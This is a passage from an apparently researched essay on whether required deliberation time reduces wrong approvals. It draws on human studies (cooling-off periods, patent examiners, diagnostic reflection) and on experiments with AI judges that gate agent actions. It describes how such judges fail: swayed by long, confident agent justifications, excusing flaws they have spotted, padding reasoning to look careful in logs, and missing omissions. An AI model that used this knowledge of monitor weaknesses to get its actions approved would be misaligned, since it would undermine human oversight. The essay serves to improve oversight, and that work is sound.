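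Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes a more direct test, an Australian study in which Harrison and Newton presented 759 consumers with cooling-off and opt-in arrangements in an online survey. Consumers who had a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when people considered the alternative better, so they seem to have left mistakes uncorrected. Harrison attributes this to familiar biases: people value a thing more once they own it, prefer to leave things as they are and find it hard to admit an error.

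Harrison's proposed remedy would reverse the default, so that a contract signed at home lapses unless the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it. The seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime. This would replace a right to cancel with something much closer to a minimum wait before approval. It would also stop some purchases that people wanted but forgot to confirm, so a fall in sales would not show that buyers were choosing better.

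### When sellers and rule-makers respond

These studies follow the people who have to wait, but sellers can also respond to the rule. Michel and Stenzel (2021) built a theoretical model of a firm that sells to customers with projection bias and adapts to the cooling-off policy the law imposes. In this model, neither a mandatory cooling-off period nor a return policy is generally better for consumers than the other, and either can fail to improve on having no policy. The rule's effect depends on the market as well as on the customers' bias.

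Michel and Stenzel also worked out which figures an analyst needs to tell whether consumers gained. For a mandatory cooling-off period, the total quantity sold is enough. For a return policy, the analyst also needs the size of the market and how often people return goods. These figures are informative only because the model specifies how the firm responds to the policy. Without a similar account of how couples and courts behave, an analyst cannot tell from a fall in divorces whether couples gained.

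Rule-makers and the people bound by their rules may also disagree about what makes a decision better. In an experiment reported in *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026), 2,702 American adults set rules for a player in a game of risk. The player could open up to 25 boxes, each worth $20, but one box contained a penalty that wiped out all the winnings. Every rule-maker could cap the number of boxes. A group of 690 could also make the player wait a day between learning the rules and choosing, and 38.7% of them did.

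Grossmann tested whether a wait would replace the cap, as it might if people saw it as a gentler way to the same end, and found that it did not. In the group that could impose a wait, 64.5% set a cap, compared with 67.9% of those who could set only a cap and whose player had to choose at once. Caps were about equally strict whether or not the rule-maker also imposed the wait. Offering the wait raised the share who restricted the player in some way from 67.9% to 78.0%. Rule-makers gave up nothing by adding a second rule, and they might have been more selective if they had.

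The rule-makers did expect time to change the player's choice. On average, they guessed that a typical player would open 12.2 boxes when choosing at once and 11.1 after a day, and they thought the right number was about 9.6. But a player who wants to maximize average earnings should open 12 or 13. By that standard, the player they imagined was already choosing well, and the wait would only have made the player more cautious, as the rule-makers preferred.

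An operator who adds a minimum deliberation step to a gate will probably keep the fixed rules too, as Grossmann's rule-makers kept their caps. In that case, any evaluation of the step should count only the errors it catches that the fixed rules would have missed.

### What a model lacks when it only runs for longer

Waiting can help people because emotion fades, new information arrives, and others have time to step in. Longer reasoning alone gives a model none of these benefits.

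Fading emotion is the main explanation for the effect of gun waits on suicide, and Lee's explanation for the fall in divorces. Nothing comparable fades while a model generates more tokens. If an agent insists in its request that a deletion is urgent, that passage is still in the judge's context after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, just as it was after 300. To imitate cooling off, the operator would have to remove the passage and ask for a fresh reading. The overnight effect in the Duke study doesn't carry over easily either. Adcock, one of its researchers, attributes it to how the brain pieces an experience together in memory overnight, whereas the judge works from a transcript it can read in full each time.

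People can learn something new during a waiting period without looking for it, as when a couple discover that living apart is worse than they expected. A model that reasons for longer about the same transcript gets no new information. A wait meant for gathering facts also loses its purpose when a lookup can supply them at once. The Brady Act imposed a five-day wait to give police time for a background check. When an instant check became available in 1998, the federal wait ended and many states dropped theirs. Likewise, an automated judge that can find out in a second who owns a branch doesn't need to deliberate for a set time first.

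The third benefit comes from other people. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* points out that police can use the wait for a gun to investigate whether the buyer is acting for someone barred from owning one. Korean couples could see a counsellor, and a consumer can ask a friend about a contract. No one else contributes while a model reasons. An operator could create a real cooling-off period by holding a risky deletion for ten minutes and notifying the user, but the user would have to be there to read the message, and operators often use an AI judge because no one is available to review decisions.

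A longer run gives the model more opportunity to think the case through, as waiting does for people. But none of these studies measured how much people used that opportunity or separated its effect from the other effects of waiting. The human evidence on cooling-off periods therefore gives little reason to expect extra reasoning alone to succeed or to fail.

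## Do reading requirements and longer review times reduce wrong approvals?

Reading requirements and review-time rules are meant to make people examine something before approving it. That makes them closer to a minimum deliberation step than cooling-off periods, which people can spend as they like. How well these rules work seems to depend on what people do with the time.

### Three readings of a bill

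Many legislatures give a bill three readings before it can become law. The practice dates from when copies were scarce and members learned what a bill contained by hearing a clerk read it out. In Britain's House of Commons, the first reading is now a formality in which a clerk reads the title without debate. Members debate the bill at the second and third readings, and a committee goes through the text in between.

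Colorado's constitution requires each chamber to read every bill at length on two separate days, unless all members present agree to skip the reading. In 2019, minority-party members of the state senate insisted on hearing a bill of about 2,000 pages, partly to slow the majority down. Senate staff had several computers read different parts of it at once, at about 650 words a minute. In *Markwell v. Cooke* (2021), the Colorado Supreme Court held that this unintelligible noise did not count as a reading. However, even an intelligible reading doesn't ensure that anyone listens.

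California took a different approach with Proposition 54, which voters passed in 2016. The legislature must publish a bill's final text in print and online at least 72 hours before either house takes its final vote, except in some emergencies. The rule gives journalists, lobbyists and affected groups time to find problems and raise them, but it doesn't require legislators to read the bill. One drawback is that a late amendment to fix a mistake restarts the 72-hour wait.

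No published study appears to measure whether three readings or a 72-hour rule leads to better laws. Such a study would need to define a bad law, which is difficult. A researcher could count how often a legislature has to correct drafting errors soon after passing a bill, and compare California with other states before and after 2016. These rules show that a reading can easily become a formality, but it remains unclear how much a genuine reading would help.

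### Contracts that people scroll past

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) measured how often people read online contracts by tracking about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did left too soon to have read much of it.

Those shoppers could ignore the contract entirely. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network and showed all of them its terms of service. The terms would take an average reader at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent 51 seconds on average, and 93% agreed to them. Nearly all of the students (98%) missed clauses that let the company share their data with their employers and take their first-born child as payment.

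A rule that made the students scroll to the end of the terms, or disabled the "agree" button for 15 minutes, would have produced a record of full compliance without giving them a reason to read. They wanted the account and probably expected the terms to be harmless, as such terms usually are. An AI judge that approves nearly everything is in a similar position in one respect, because almost every case it examines closely will turn out to be fine.

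### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examination is much closer to an approval gate. An examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, and a wrong approval gives someone a monopoly they should not have. American examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application. They spend part of that time searching for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that might show the invention was already known.

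The best evidence on review time comes from the US Patent Office, where each step up the pay scale cuts the hours an examiner has per application by roughly 10–15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses data on 1.4 million applications to follow about 9,000 examiners through their careers. It compares each examiner with the same examiner at other grades, so the results don't depend on more lenient people rising higher. Supervisors assign applications largely at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were not getting better inventions.

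Grant rates rose with every promotion. The overall grant rate was 68%, and the same examiner granted patents 18.6 percentage points more often at GS-14 than at GS-7. The difference was 10.3 points when Frakes and Wasserman also accounted for years of experience. The timing supports their view that examiners granted more patents because they had less time to review them. The grant rate jumped when an examiner reached GS-14 and then fell gradually over the following years, as if the examiner was learning to work within the shorter allotment.

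Examiners also used their time differently at higher grades. Obviousness is the slowest ground for rejection because showing it usually means piecing together several earlier documents. Its share of all rejections fell by about five percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted. That share fell by five points, or by two after accounting for experience.

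The extra grants could have been correct, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. American patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be granted in both places than those granted by GS-7 examiners. The extra grants were perhaps a seventh to a quarter of the patents GS-14 examiners granted. If they caused the whole decline, they must have succeeded abroad far less often than the average patent.

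The main objection is that promotion also brings lighter supervision. Examiners gain authority to sign off on some decisions partway through GS-13 and on all of them at GS-14, so they might grant more patents because nobody checks their work. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no such authority, and the most time-consuming rejections fell the most. The data can't rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their checks at those earlier promotions, but it is less clear why they would do so each time and then tighten them again.

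Foreign decisions are also an imperfect standard. A patent on an invention rejected in Europe may still be valid in the United States, and inventors who file in three places are not typical. I therefore think the size of the quality effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly well supported.

An evaluation of a review process should also count the good applications it rejects. According to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, applicants rejected by time-pressed examiners were no more likely to appeal, so time pressure seems to have increased wrong approvals but not wrong rejections. The law helps explain this, because an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejection must grant the patent, so running out of time leads to approval. An AI judge told to block anything it could not clear would instead make wrong rejections when it ran out of time.

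The policy estimates go beyond the evidence. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman argued that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points. That is close to the larger of their two estimates, and it assumes that giving examiners more time reverses the effect of taking it away. Jotwell reports that the extra work is projected to cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation. Even if only part of that is right, the savings could cover the cost of the added review time, mainly because wrongly granted patents are so expensive to dispute later.

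### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return has committed to act on most applications by a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label.

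Withdrawals are rare, so these figures are very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the dataset contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

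The drug evidence also has a selection problem that better records would not solve. Reviewers can approve straightforward drugs early, so those still undecided near the deadline may be the ones with worrying data. These drugs might have caused more problems however long the review took. The patent study avoids this problem because an examiner's promotion is unrelated to the merits of the next application. The drug evidence is therefore consistent with the patent evidence but adds little to it.

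### Telling doctors to slow down

Patent examiners can use extra hours to search for documents they haven't seen. But in most experiments on medical diagnosis, doctors work only from a written case, so extra time gives them no new information. Their situation resembles that of an AI judge that reasons for longer about a fixed transcript.

Just asking people to be more careful seems to do very little. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 computer-based cases to 204 Canadian residents (doctors in specialist training). They told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds per case and got 45.0% right, compared with 69 seconds and 44.5% for the quick group. The groups took the test in different years and were not randomly assigned, but a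 large benefit would have been hidden only if they had differed considerably in ability.

In both groups, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones, probably because doctors spend longer on cases they find hard. An operator reviewing an AI judge's records could find the same pattern and wrongly conclude that long deliberation causes errors.

More structured instructions have done better in some trials. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents in Rotterdam first reviewed six cases and then quickly diagnosed eight others. Four of the eight resembled cases they had just reviewed but had different diagnoses. The residents then reanalysed the findings in those four cases step by step. Average scores, out of 4, rose from 1.55 to 2.03 among second-year residents and from 2.03 to 2.31 among first-years.

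The experimenters chose cases designed to mislead for a second look, but an operator doesn't know in advance which cases need one. In an editorial quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), the physicians Steven Pauker and John Wong noted that the study hadn't considered the extra time reflection takes, and said doctors would have to use reflection selectively.

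The trial also could not show whether the structure mattered or whether any second look would have worked. *Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues) later tested this with 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss specialist exam in internal medicine. Each physician gave a quick first diagnosis for eight difficult cases, then saw each case again and gave a final diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four versions of the second look. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with half a point for a partly correct diagnosis.

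| Instruction for the second look | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond giving a final diagnosis | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Write down findings that support the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Write down findings that contradict it | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Write down both | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Across all four groups, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The group that simply looked again improved least, which is consistent with writing down evidence being helpful, but the trial was too small to establish that, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Even after the second look, the physicians earned only about a quarter of the available points.

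In one study, a longer procedure did not make medical students' diagnoses more accurate. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) reports an experiment in which 186 students in Dublin diagnosed four cases. A control group gave its first impression. The others wrote down a first diagnosis and then either two or six alternatives, listing the findings for and against each one, and finally ranked them all. The control group was right 47% of the time, while the final diagnoses of the other students were right 42% of the time with two alternatives and 41% with six.

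These students changed 30 diagnoses from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The difference is small enough to be chance, but reconsideration is worthwhile only if it corrects more diagnoses than it spoils, and there is no sign that it did. The form required some students to name six alternatives, but they came up with only three on average.

### Thinking before seeing an AI's advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested 199 people who made decisions with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. Some saw the advice immediately, with either an explanation or a statement of how uncertain it was. Others used a cognitive forcing function, a design meant to make people think before they can accept advice. Depending on the version, they had to make their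 own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click to request it.

People who used the forcing designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw advice with an explanation. They also liked those designs less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The 30-second wait is close to a pure minimum-time requirement, since a participant could have sat through it without thinking about the meal. But the main comparison pooled the three designs, so it doesn't show whether waiting alone was enough.

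The order of steps may matter more here than the time spent, because someone who has already examined the meal has something to compare with the AI's suggestion. At a gate, an operator could similarly have the judge assess a command before it reads the agent's argument for running it.

### Does the explanation hold up?

One explanation for much of this evidence is that required time helps when people spend it examining evidence they would otherwise have missed, and does little when they can satisfy the rule without doing so. Mamede and Schmidt (2017) reached a similar view in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, a review of diagnostic research. They found the largest benefits when instructions confronted physicians with evidence from the case, and contradictory results for other forms of reflection.

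The patent study fits well, because examiners with more time contributed more prior art and made more of the rejections that depend on it. The computers in the Colorado senate and the 51-second contract readings also fit, at least as examples of time that nobody spent examining anything. The half-point gain from telling residents to be thorough fits too.

Other results fit less well. In *Think Twice*, Mamede and Schmidt tested their own idea, which implied that looking for evidence against the first diagnosis would help most because people tend to overlook it. But the group that looked only for supporting evidence improved most. The Dublin students are a clearer exception. Their procedure made them review the evidence for and against every diagnosis they named, and they did no better than students who wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind.

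Lambe and colleagues suggest that students may already reason analytically, so their first impressions were less hasty than they looked. The students also often failed to recognise the right answer after thinking of it. They listed the correct diagnosis about 70% of the time but chose it only about 42% of the time. This agrees with Norman's (2024) review, *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, which attributes diagnostic errors to missing knowledge rather than to fast thinking. The explanation should therefore add that examining evidence helps only if the person knows enough to see what it means. The evidence need not be new, since the residents in Rotterdam improved by going back over findings they had already read.

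The extra time may instead have helped because patent examiners were short of it and knew it. In a 2010 report for the Patent Office that Frakes and Wasserman quote, one junior examiner described the work as "essentially fighting for my life". More hours remove a limit for someone in that position, but the people signing up for a social network had all the time they wanted and chose to use less than a minute. So the successful case differs from the failures in two ways: the examiners had new evidence to find, and they wanted more time. None of these studies separates the two explanations.

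For AI judges, raising a limit on reasoning is different from imposing a minimum. A judge cut short by a low effort setting is like the hurried patent examiner, and the patent result gives some reason to expect that more reasoning would help it. A judge that has already decided to approve but must keep writing is more like the student with the terms of service on the screen, so the extra reasoning may not help.

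The medical trials come closest to that second situation, and their results range from no gain to a modest gain. All of them used written cases. *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (2023), a later review, still lists the benefits in real practice as a question for further research.

### What a judge can do with 2,000 tokens

A token minimum is about the easiest kind of reading requirement to satisfy. In the branch-deletion example, a judge required to write 2,000 tokens can restate the request, describe the command, note that deletion is a serious matter and conclude that the user asked for it. This would look careful in a log without revealing whether a colleague had committed work to one of the branches that morning.

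The comparison with people is limited because a model processes every word it writes, while a bored student can look away from the contract. Even repetitive text might therefore occasionally lead a model to notice something, though only experiments on models can show how often. But the human evidence gives operators no reason to assume that a longer deliberation is a more careful one.

A written review of named evidence would be safer, provided that software checks it. If the judge had to name the last person to commit to each branch, the software could compare the answer with the repository before accepting an approval. The Patent Office does roughly the reverse. Examiners must set out their grounds for rejecting an application but need essentially no justification to allow one, so approving is easier for an examiner in a hurry.

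A verified lookup shows only that the judge had the facts. The Dublin students often had the correct diagnosis on the page but chose another. Similarly, a judge could record that a colleague committed to the branch that morning and still approve the deletion. To test whether either requirement reduces wrong approvals, an operator could run the judge on harmful and harmless requests with known answers under four conditions: with neither the lookup nor the 2,000-token minimum, with only the lookup, with only the minimum, and with both. This would take an afternoon and would separate the effect of evidence from the effect of length, which none of the human studies did.

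## Do AI judges make fewer errors when they reason for longer?

Reasoning usually makes AI judges more accurate, most clearly when a verdict depends on checking something step by step. The gains are smaller on questions of safety and general knowledge, and they tend to shrink as the reasoning gets longer.

### Judges with and without reasoning

*Reasoning Is Not Free* tested three small open models from the Qwen3 family as judges, each with its reasoning mode on and off. The judges chose between pairs of answers from three public test sets (JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2) in which the right choice is labelled. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. It removed between a quarter and a third of the errors, but used about six times as many tokens for the two larger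 models and 19 times as many for the smallest. The judges wrote a short explanation before their verdict even with reasoning off, so the test is closer to a comparison of short and long reasoning than of reasoning and none.

Reasoning improved the judge most in mathematics and coding. It helped little in safety and general knowledge, and sometimes made the judge worse. *Reasoning Is Not Free* explains this with three patterns and illustrates each with a case.

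Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something. One problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge chose the more detailed answer, which contained a counting error. When it reasoned, it did the calculation itself and chose the right answer.

Reasoning doesn't make an AI judge more accurate when the better answer is obvious. In one example, a judge compared two answers to the question of why Mars looks red. One answer named iron oxide and the other copper oxide, and the judge correctly chose iron oxide both with and without reasoning.

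Reasoning can also hurt by leading the judge to weigh irrelevant details. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the reasoning judge marked down the better answer partly over minor points, such as which arm to test. But it also accepted the other answer's wrong conclusion, so it may have lacked the medical knowledge. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

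Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, give exact figures by category for an overlapping set of Qwen3 models on RewardBench. They also tried giving the judge a rubric, a written list of what to look for, with reasoning off. These are the accuracy figures for the largest model they tested, which has 4 billion parameters:

| Category | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning |
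|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |

The safety row matters most for an approval gate because the task resembles deciding whether an action is allowed. The judge should prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous and a helpful answer when it only sounds dangerous. Reasoning helped the 4-billion-parameter model a little, but the rubric helped it much more. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reasoning left safety accuracy at about 72%, while the rubric raised it to 84%. The smallest model did no better than chance on safety with either.

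Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgments depend on policy, and a rubric states that policy. A judge can have both a rubric and room to reason, but this comparison did not test the two together. For the branch deletion, the result suggests that an operator should first write down what "clean up" does and does not authorise. Without that rule, a judge may use its extra tokens to guess what is authorised.

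Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge harder to distract. When the experimenters inserted a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, its verdicts were 91.8% consistent when it reasoned and 86.6% when it did not. When they padded the worse answer to make it longer, consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. This resistance would be useful at an approval gate, because an agent seeking approval may well supply a long, confident justification.

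### When a quick verdict does as well

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found much weaker benefits. It tested 13 small models as judges in two settings, one that required a verdict within 10 tokens and one that let the judge reason first, up to 8,192 tokens. The judge saw one answer at a time and called it correct or incorrect, which resembles approving an action more than choosing between two answers does. Each model judged 64,824 answers in each setting.

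Seven of the 13 models scored higher with reasoning, on average across all subjects, and six scored higher without it. The weakest model gained the most, rising from 43.2% to 65.5%. All four models that scored above 88% with a quick verdict scored 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points lower with reasoning.

Laddha and colleagues' results by subject seem to contradict *Reasoning Is Not Free*. Quick verdicts did better for eight of the 13 models in mathematics, while reasoning did better for eight on general questions. The most likely explanation is that they gave their judges the correct answer. A judge with an answer key can mark a mathematics problem by comparing two numbers, so it has little to work out. Their quick prompt also told the judge to look only at the final answer, which was all that determined the official label. A judge that reasoned about the working might reject a correct answer because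 it found a flawed step, which would count as an error.

The answer key is only part of the explanation, because the judges also had one for the general questions. On WinoGrande, one of those tests, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 71.4% with a quick verdict and 94.6% with reasoning. Still, the mathematics result fits the first pattern, since reasoning helps with verification only when something is left to verify. A judge that can look up who owns a branch is in much the same position as one with an answer key.

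Reasoning also changed how judges responded to an instruction to be strict. With 10-token verdicts, a strict prompt lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 88.2% to 86.9%. With reasoning, the same prompt lowered it from 87.6% to 75.7%, apparently because the reasoning led the model to reject correct answers. An operator who tells a judge to be careful and makes it reason at length could therefore get many more false rejections. But reasoning can also reduce a prompt's effect. A prompt to be lenient lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by about 10 points with quick verdicts and by only 2.4 points with reasoning.

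### More reasoning against less

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, found that judges that already reasoned improved steadily when they reasoned more. The judges read 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems and had to find the first wrong step, or report that there was none. Human experts had already labelled the errors. Judges lost marks for missing an error, naming the wrong step or reporting an error in a correct solution.

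The experimenters increased the judge's reasoning in two ways. They had it assess the whole solution eight times and took a majority vote, or they had it reason about and assess each step separately. Solutions averaged 7.6 steps, so the two methods used about the same amount of compute. They then combined the methods by taking votes on every step.

| Judge | One reading | Majority of eight readings | Each step separately | Votes on each step |
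|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Every increase in reasoning improved the score, but the increases were expensive. Reading a solution eight times instead of once raised the two larger models' scores by just over two points. Assessing each step separately improved scores more at about the same cost. The modest gains from voting across repeated readings are consistent with the earlier calculation about shared errors. Separate assessment may help more because it makes the judge examine steps it might otherwise skim.

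Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a compulsory procedure, because the software required a judgment on every step, however sure the judge was. It supports requiring a judge to check specified items one at a time. It is much weaker evidence about requiring a judge to write 2,000 tokens on whatever it chooses, because each step gave the model a new question to answer. An agent's proposed action also may not divide into steps as neatly as mathematics does.

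In a harder test, *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used research proposals describing experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw. In some copies, the method being tested could use information from the test data. A typical proposal ran to about 1,050 words, and the flaw changed only about 2% of the text. The judge saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one.

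AI judges often favour an answer because of where it appears, so the experimenters showed each of the 1,858 pairs twice, with the order swapped. They counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the original both times. A judge that always chose the first proposal would be right in half of the presentations but would score zero on this both-orders measure, and one that guessed at random would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right in about 66% of presentations but in both orders on only 43% of pairs. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the both-orders measure.

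The experimenters then ran several models at different effort settings on a sample of 1,000 pairs. Every model became more accurate as it used more tokens, but the gains shrank at higher settings. Opus 5 at its lowest effort matched or beat most other models at their best. An operator whose judge makes too many errors may therefore gain more by switching to a better model than by making the current one reason for longer.

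At low effort in the same experiment, the Gemini and GPT models wrote roughly ten times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.7. This makes it difficult to set any token minimum, because one that doubled one model's reasoning could have no effect on another's.

Some of the errors in *Tampered ML* may not be real errors. Human reviewers found a real and consequential flaw in an estimated 86% of the pairs, and the rate was lower among pairs that all the leading models got wrong. This limits how high any judge can be expected to score, but it doesn't explain why scores rose with effort.

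How much a judge gains from more reasoning effort depends partly on how much room it has to improve. In the comparison described earlier, judges did about as well at low effort as at default effort, but they had nearly mastered that test. They have much more room to improve at finding flaws planted in research.

More reasoning effort also seems to make verdicts more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often judges contradict themselves, for example by changing their preference when two answers swap places. When verdicts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, although consistent verdicts can be wrong too. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b contradicted itself less at high effort than at low, but the paper calls the benefit of deeper reasoning minor. Having the judge write its criteria once for each question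 and apply them to every pair of answers helped more, cutting order-related contradictions by 16%.

### Telling the judge what to look for

Ebadian and colleagues also found that in many wrong verdicts, the judge identified the planted flaw while reasoning, but then excused it as standard practice or accepted the proposal's own justification for it. In one case, a judge noticed that a proposal leaked information it should have withheld, but preferred that proposal because it disclosed the leak openly.

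Some errors seem to come from how the judge weighs a problem rather than from a failure to find it. To test whether better directions would help, the experimenters returned to 896 pairs of proposals that at least one of three leading models had misjudged. They told the judge that one proposal contained a flaw and asked which one. In another version, they also named the type of flaw, such as an unfair comparison. Both hints improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and naming the type of flaw added the most. The judges evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but did not use it well when asked only which proposal was sounder.

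These hints cannot be used directly at an approval gate. In a pair, exactly one proposal contains the planted flaw, so the hint is always true. At a gate, most actions are fine, and a judge told that every action contains a flaw will reject many good ones. Another version of the prompt, better suited to a gate, gave the judge separate reviews of the two proposals, with the problems sorted by severity, and did not reveal that either had been tampered with. This also improved both models' scores, especially those of Opus 4.7. A gate could require a similar review of a single action.

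An experiment on medical notes shows how much the value of reasoning depends on the judge's instructions. Some doctors use AI systems to draft notes from recorded consultations, and a second model may check the note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges detect missing facts. They removed a known fact from copies of complete notes and measured how often the judge scored the incomplete copy lower than the original. A tie counted as half, so a judge that could not tell the two apart would score 0.5.

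The judge answered the same prompts under two settings. In one, reasoning was off and the answer was limited to 1,024 tokens. In the other, the judge had high reasoning effort and a limit of 12,000 tokens. The table gives results on 131 pairs with a missing fact.

| Prompt | Reasoning off | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to check accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 | 0.699 |
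| Carefully engineered prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Prompt written by an automatic optimiser | 0.546 | 0.669 |

The optimiser's prompt gained most from reasoning. With that prompt, the judge had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which it could hardly do without room to write the list. The engineered prompt gained only about 0.01, which could easily be chance. Its worked examples may already have supplied most of what reasoning would have added, but the experiment did not test that.

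Fox and colleagues also tried medium effort with the plain instruction. This scored 0.641, so most of the gain came from the first increase in effort.

A different procedure, which used no reasoning, did better than all of these prompts. A model first extracted about 39 facts from the transcript, and the judge then had to mark each one as present in the note or absent. This procedure scored 0.786. The best single prompt, which combined a list of facts with high reasoning effort, scored 0.699 and cost about three times as much as the procedure's checking stage. The result resembles Kim and colleagues' finding on mathematics, because requiring a verdict on each item worked better than a general invitation to think.

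Reasoning did not help the judges with one kind of omission. When a fact was missing from its proper place but was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, they stayed close to 0.5 at every effort level tested. The judges seem to share this error, and a longer minimum deliberation would probably not have fixed it.

### Choosing between two answers and approving one

In most of these experiments, the judge chose between two answers or ranked them, whereas a judge at a gate usually has to decide whether a single action is good enough.

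An AI judge can be good at ranking notes but of little use for deciding which ones to approve. If it gives a flawed note 8 out of 10 and a complete one 9, the ranking is correct, but a gate that approves anything scoring 8 or more would let both through. Using Fox and colleagues' engineered prompt, the judge scored 0.639 at ranking pairs on their full test set. When it judged notes one at a time against the prompt's own passing mark, it flagged only 8.4% of the incomplete ones.

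*Tampered ML* found a similar drop. Every model's accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points when it scored each research proposal without seeing the other version. Opus 5 was still the most accurate, but it scored the original above the tampered copy only 68.8% of the time. This measure still depends on comparing the two scores afterwards and sets no passing mark.

Accuracy on paired choices also doesn't show whether an approval gate would tend to approve flawed proposals or reject sound ones. A judge that prefers a flawed proposal to a sound one may have rated the first too high, the second too low, or both. An improvement in paired accuracy from 70% to 78% therefore can't be used to estimate how many false approvals a gate would avoid or how many false rejections it would add.

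The medical study has the best available figures on both false approvals and false rejections, from 293 notes with a missing fact and 112 complete ones. If an operator accepts false rejections on at most 10% of complete notes, a judge using the optimiser's prompt without reasoning could catch at most 7.7% of the incomplete notes. With high reasoning effort, the judge caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. The false approval rate fell from at least 92% to 63%, which greater strictness alone does not explain.

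Some of that improvement may come from how the experimenters used the judge. The 36.9% comes from a majority of three runs, although single runs gave similar results, and the experimenters chose the passing mark after seeing the first run's scores. That mark failed on real notes from commercial products, so they had to set a new one. The judge is also a weak safeguard, because it misses nearly two-thirds of incomplete notes. I still think this is the strongest evidence here that reasoning can reduce false approvals without a matching rise in false rejections, at least when the prompt gives the judge a procedure to follow.

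Kim and colleagues' results look more like a trade-off between wrongly approving solutions and wrongly rejecting them. Judges that assessed solutions step by step were more often right when they approved one than judges that assessed whole solutions at once, but they also rejected more correct solutions. This is expected when a solution passes only if every step is approved.

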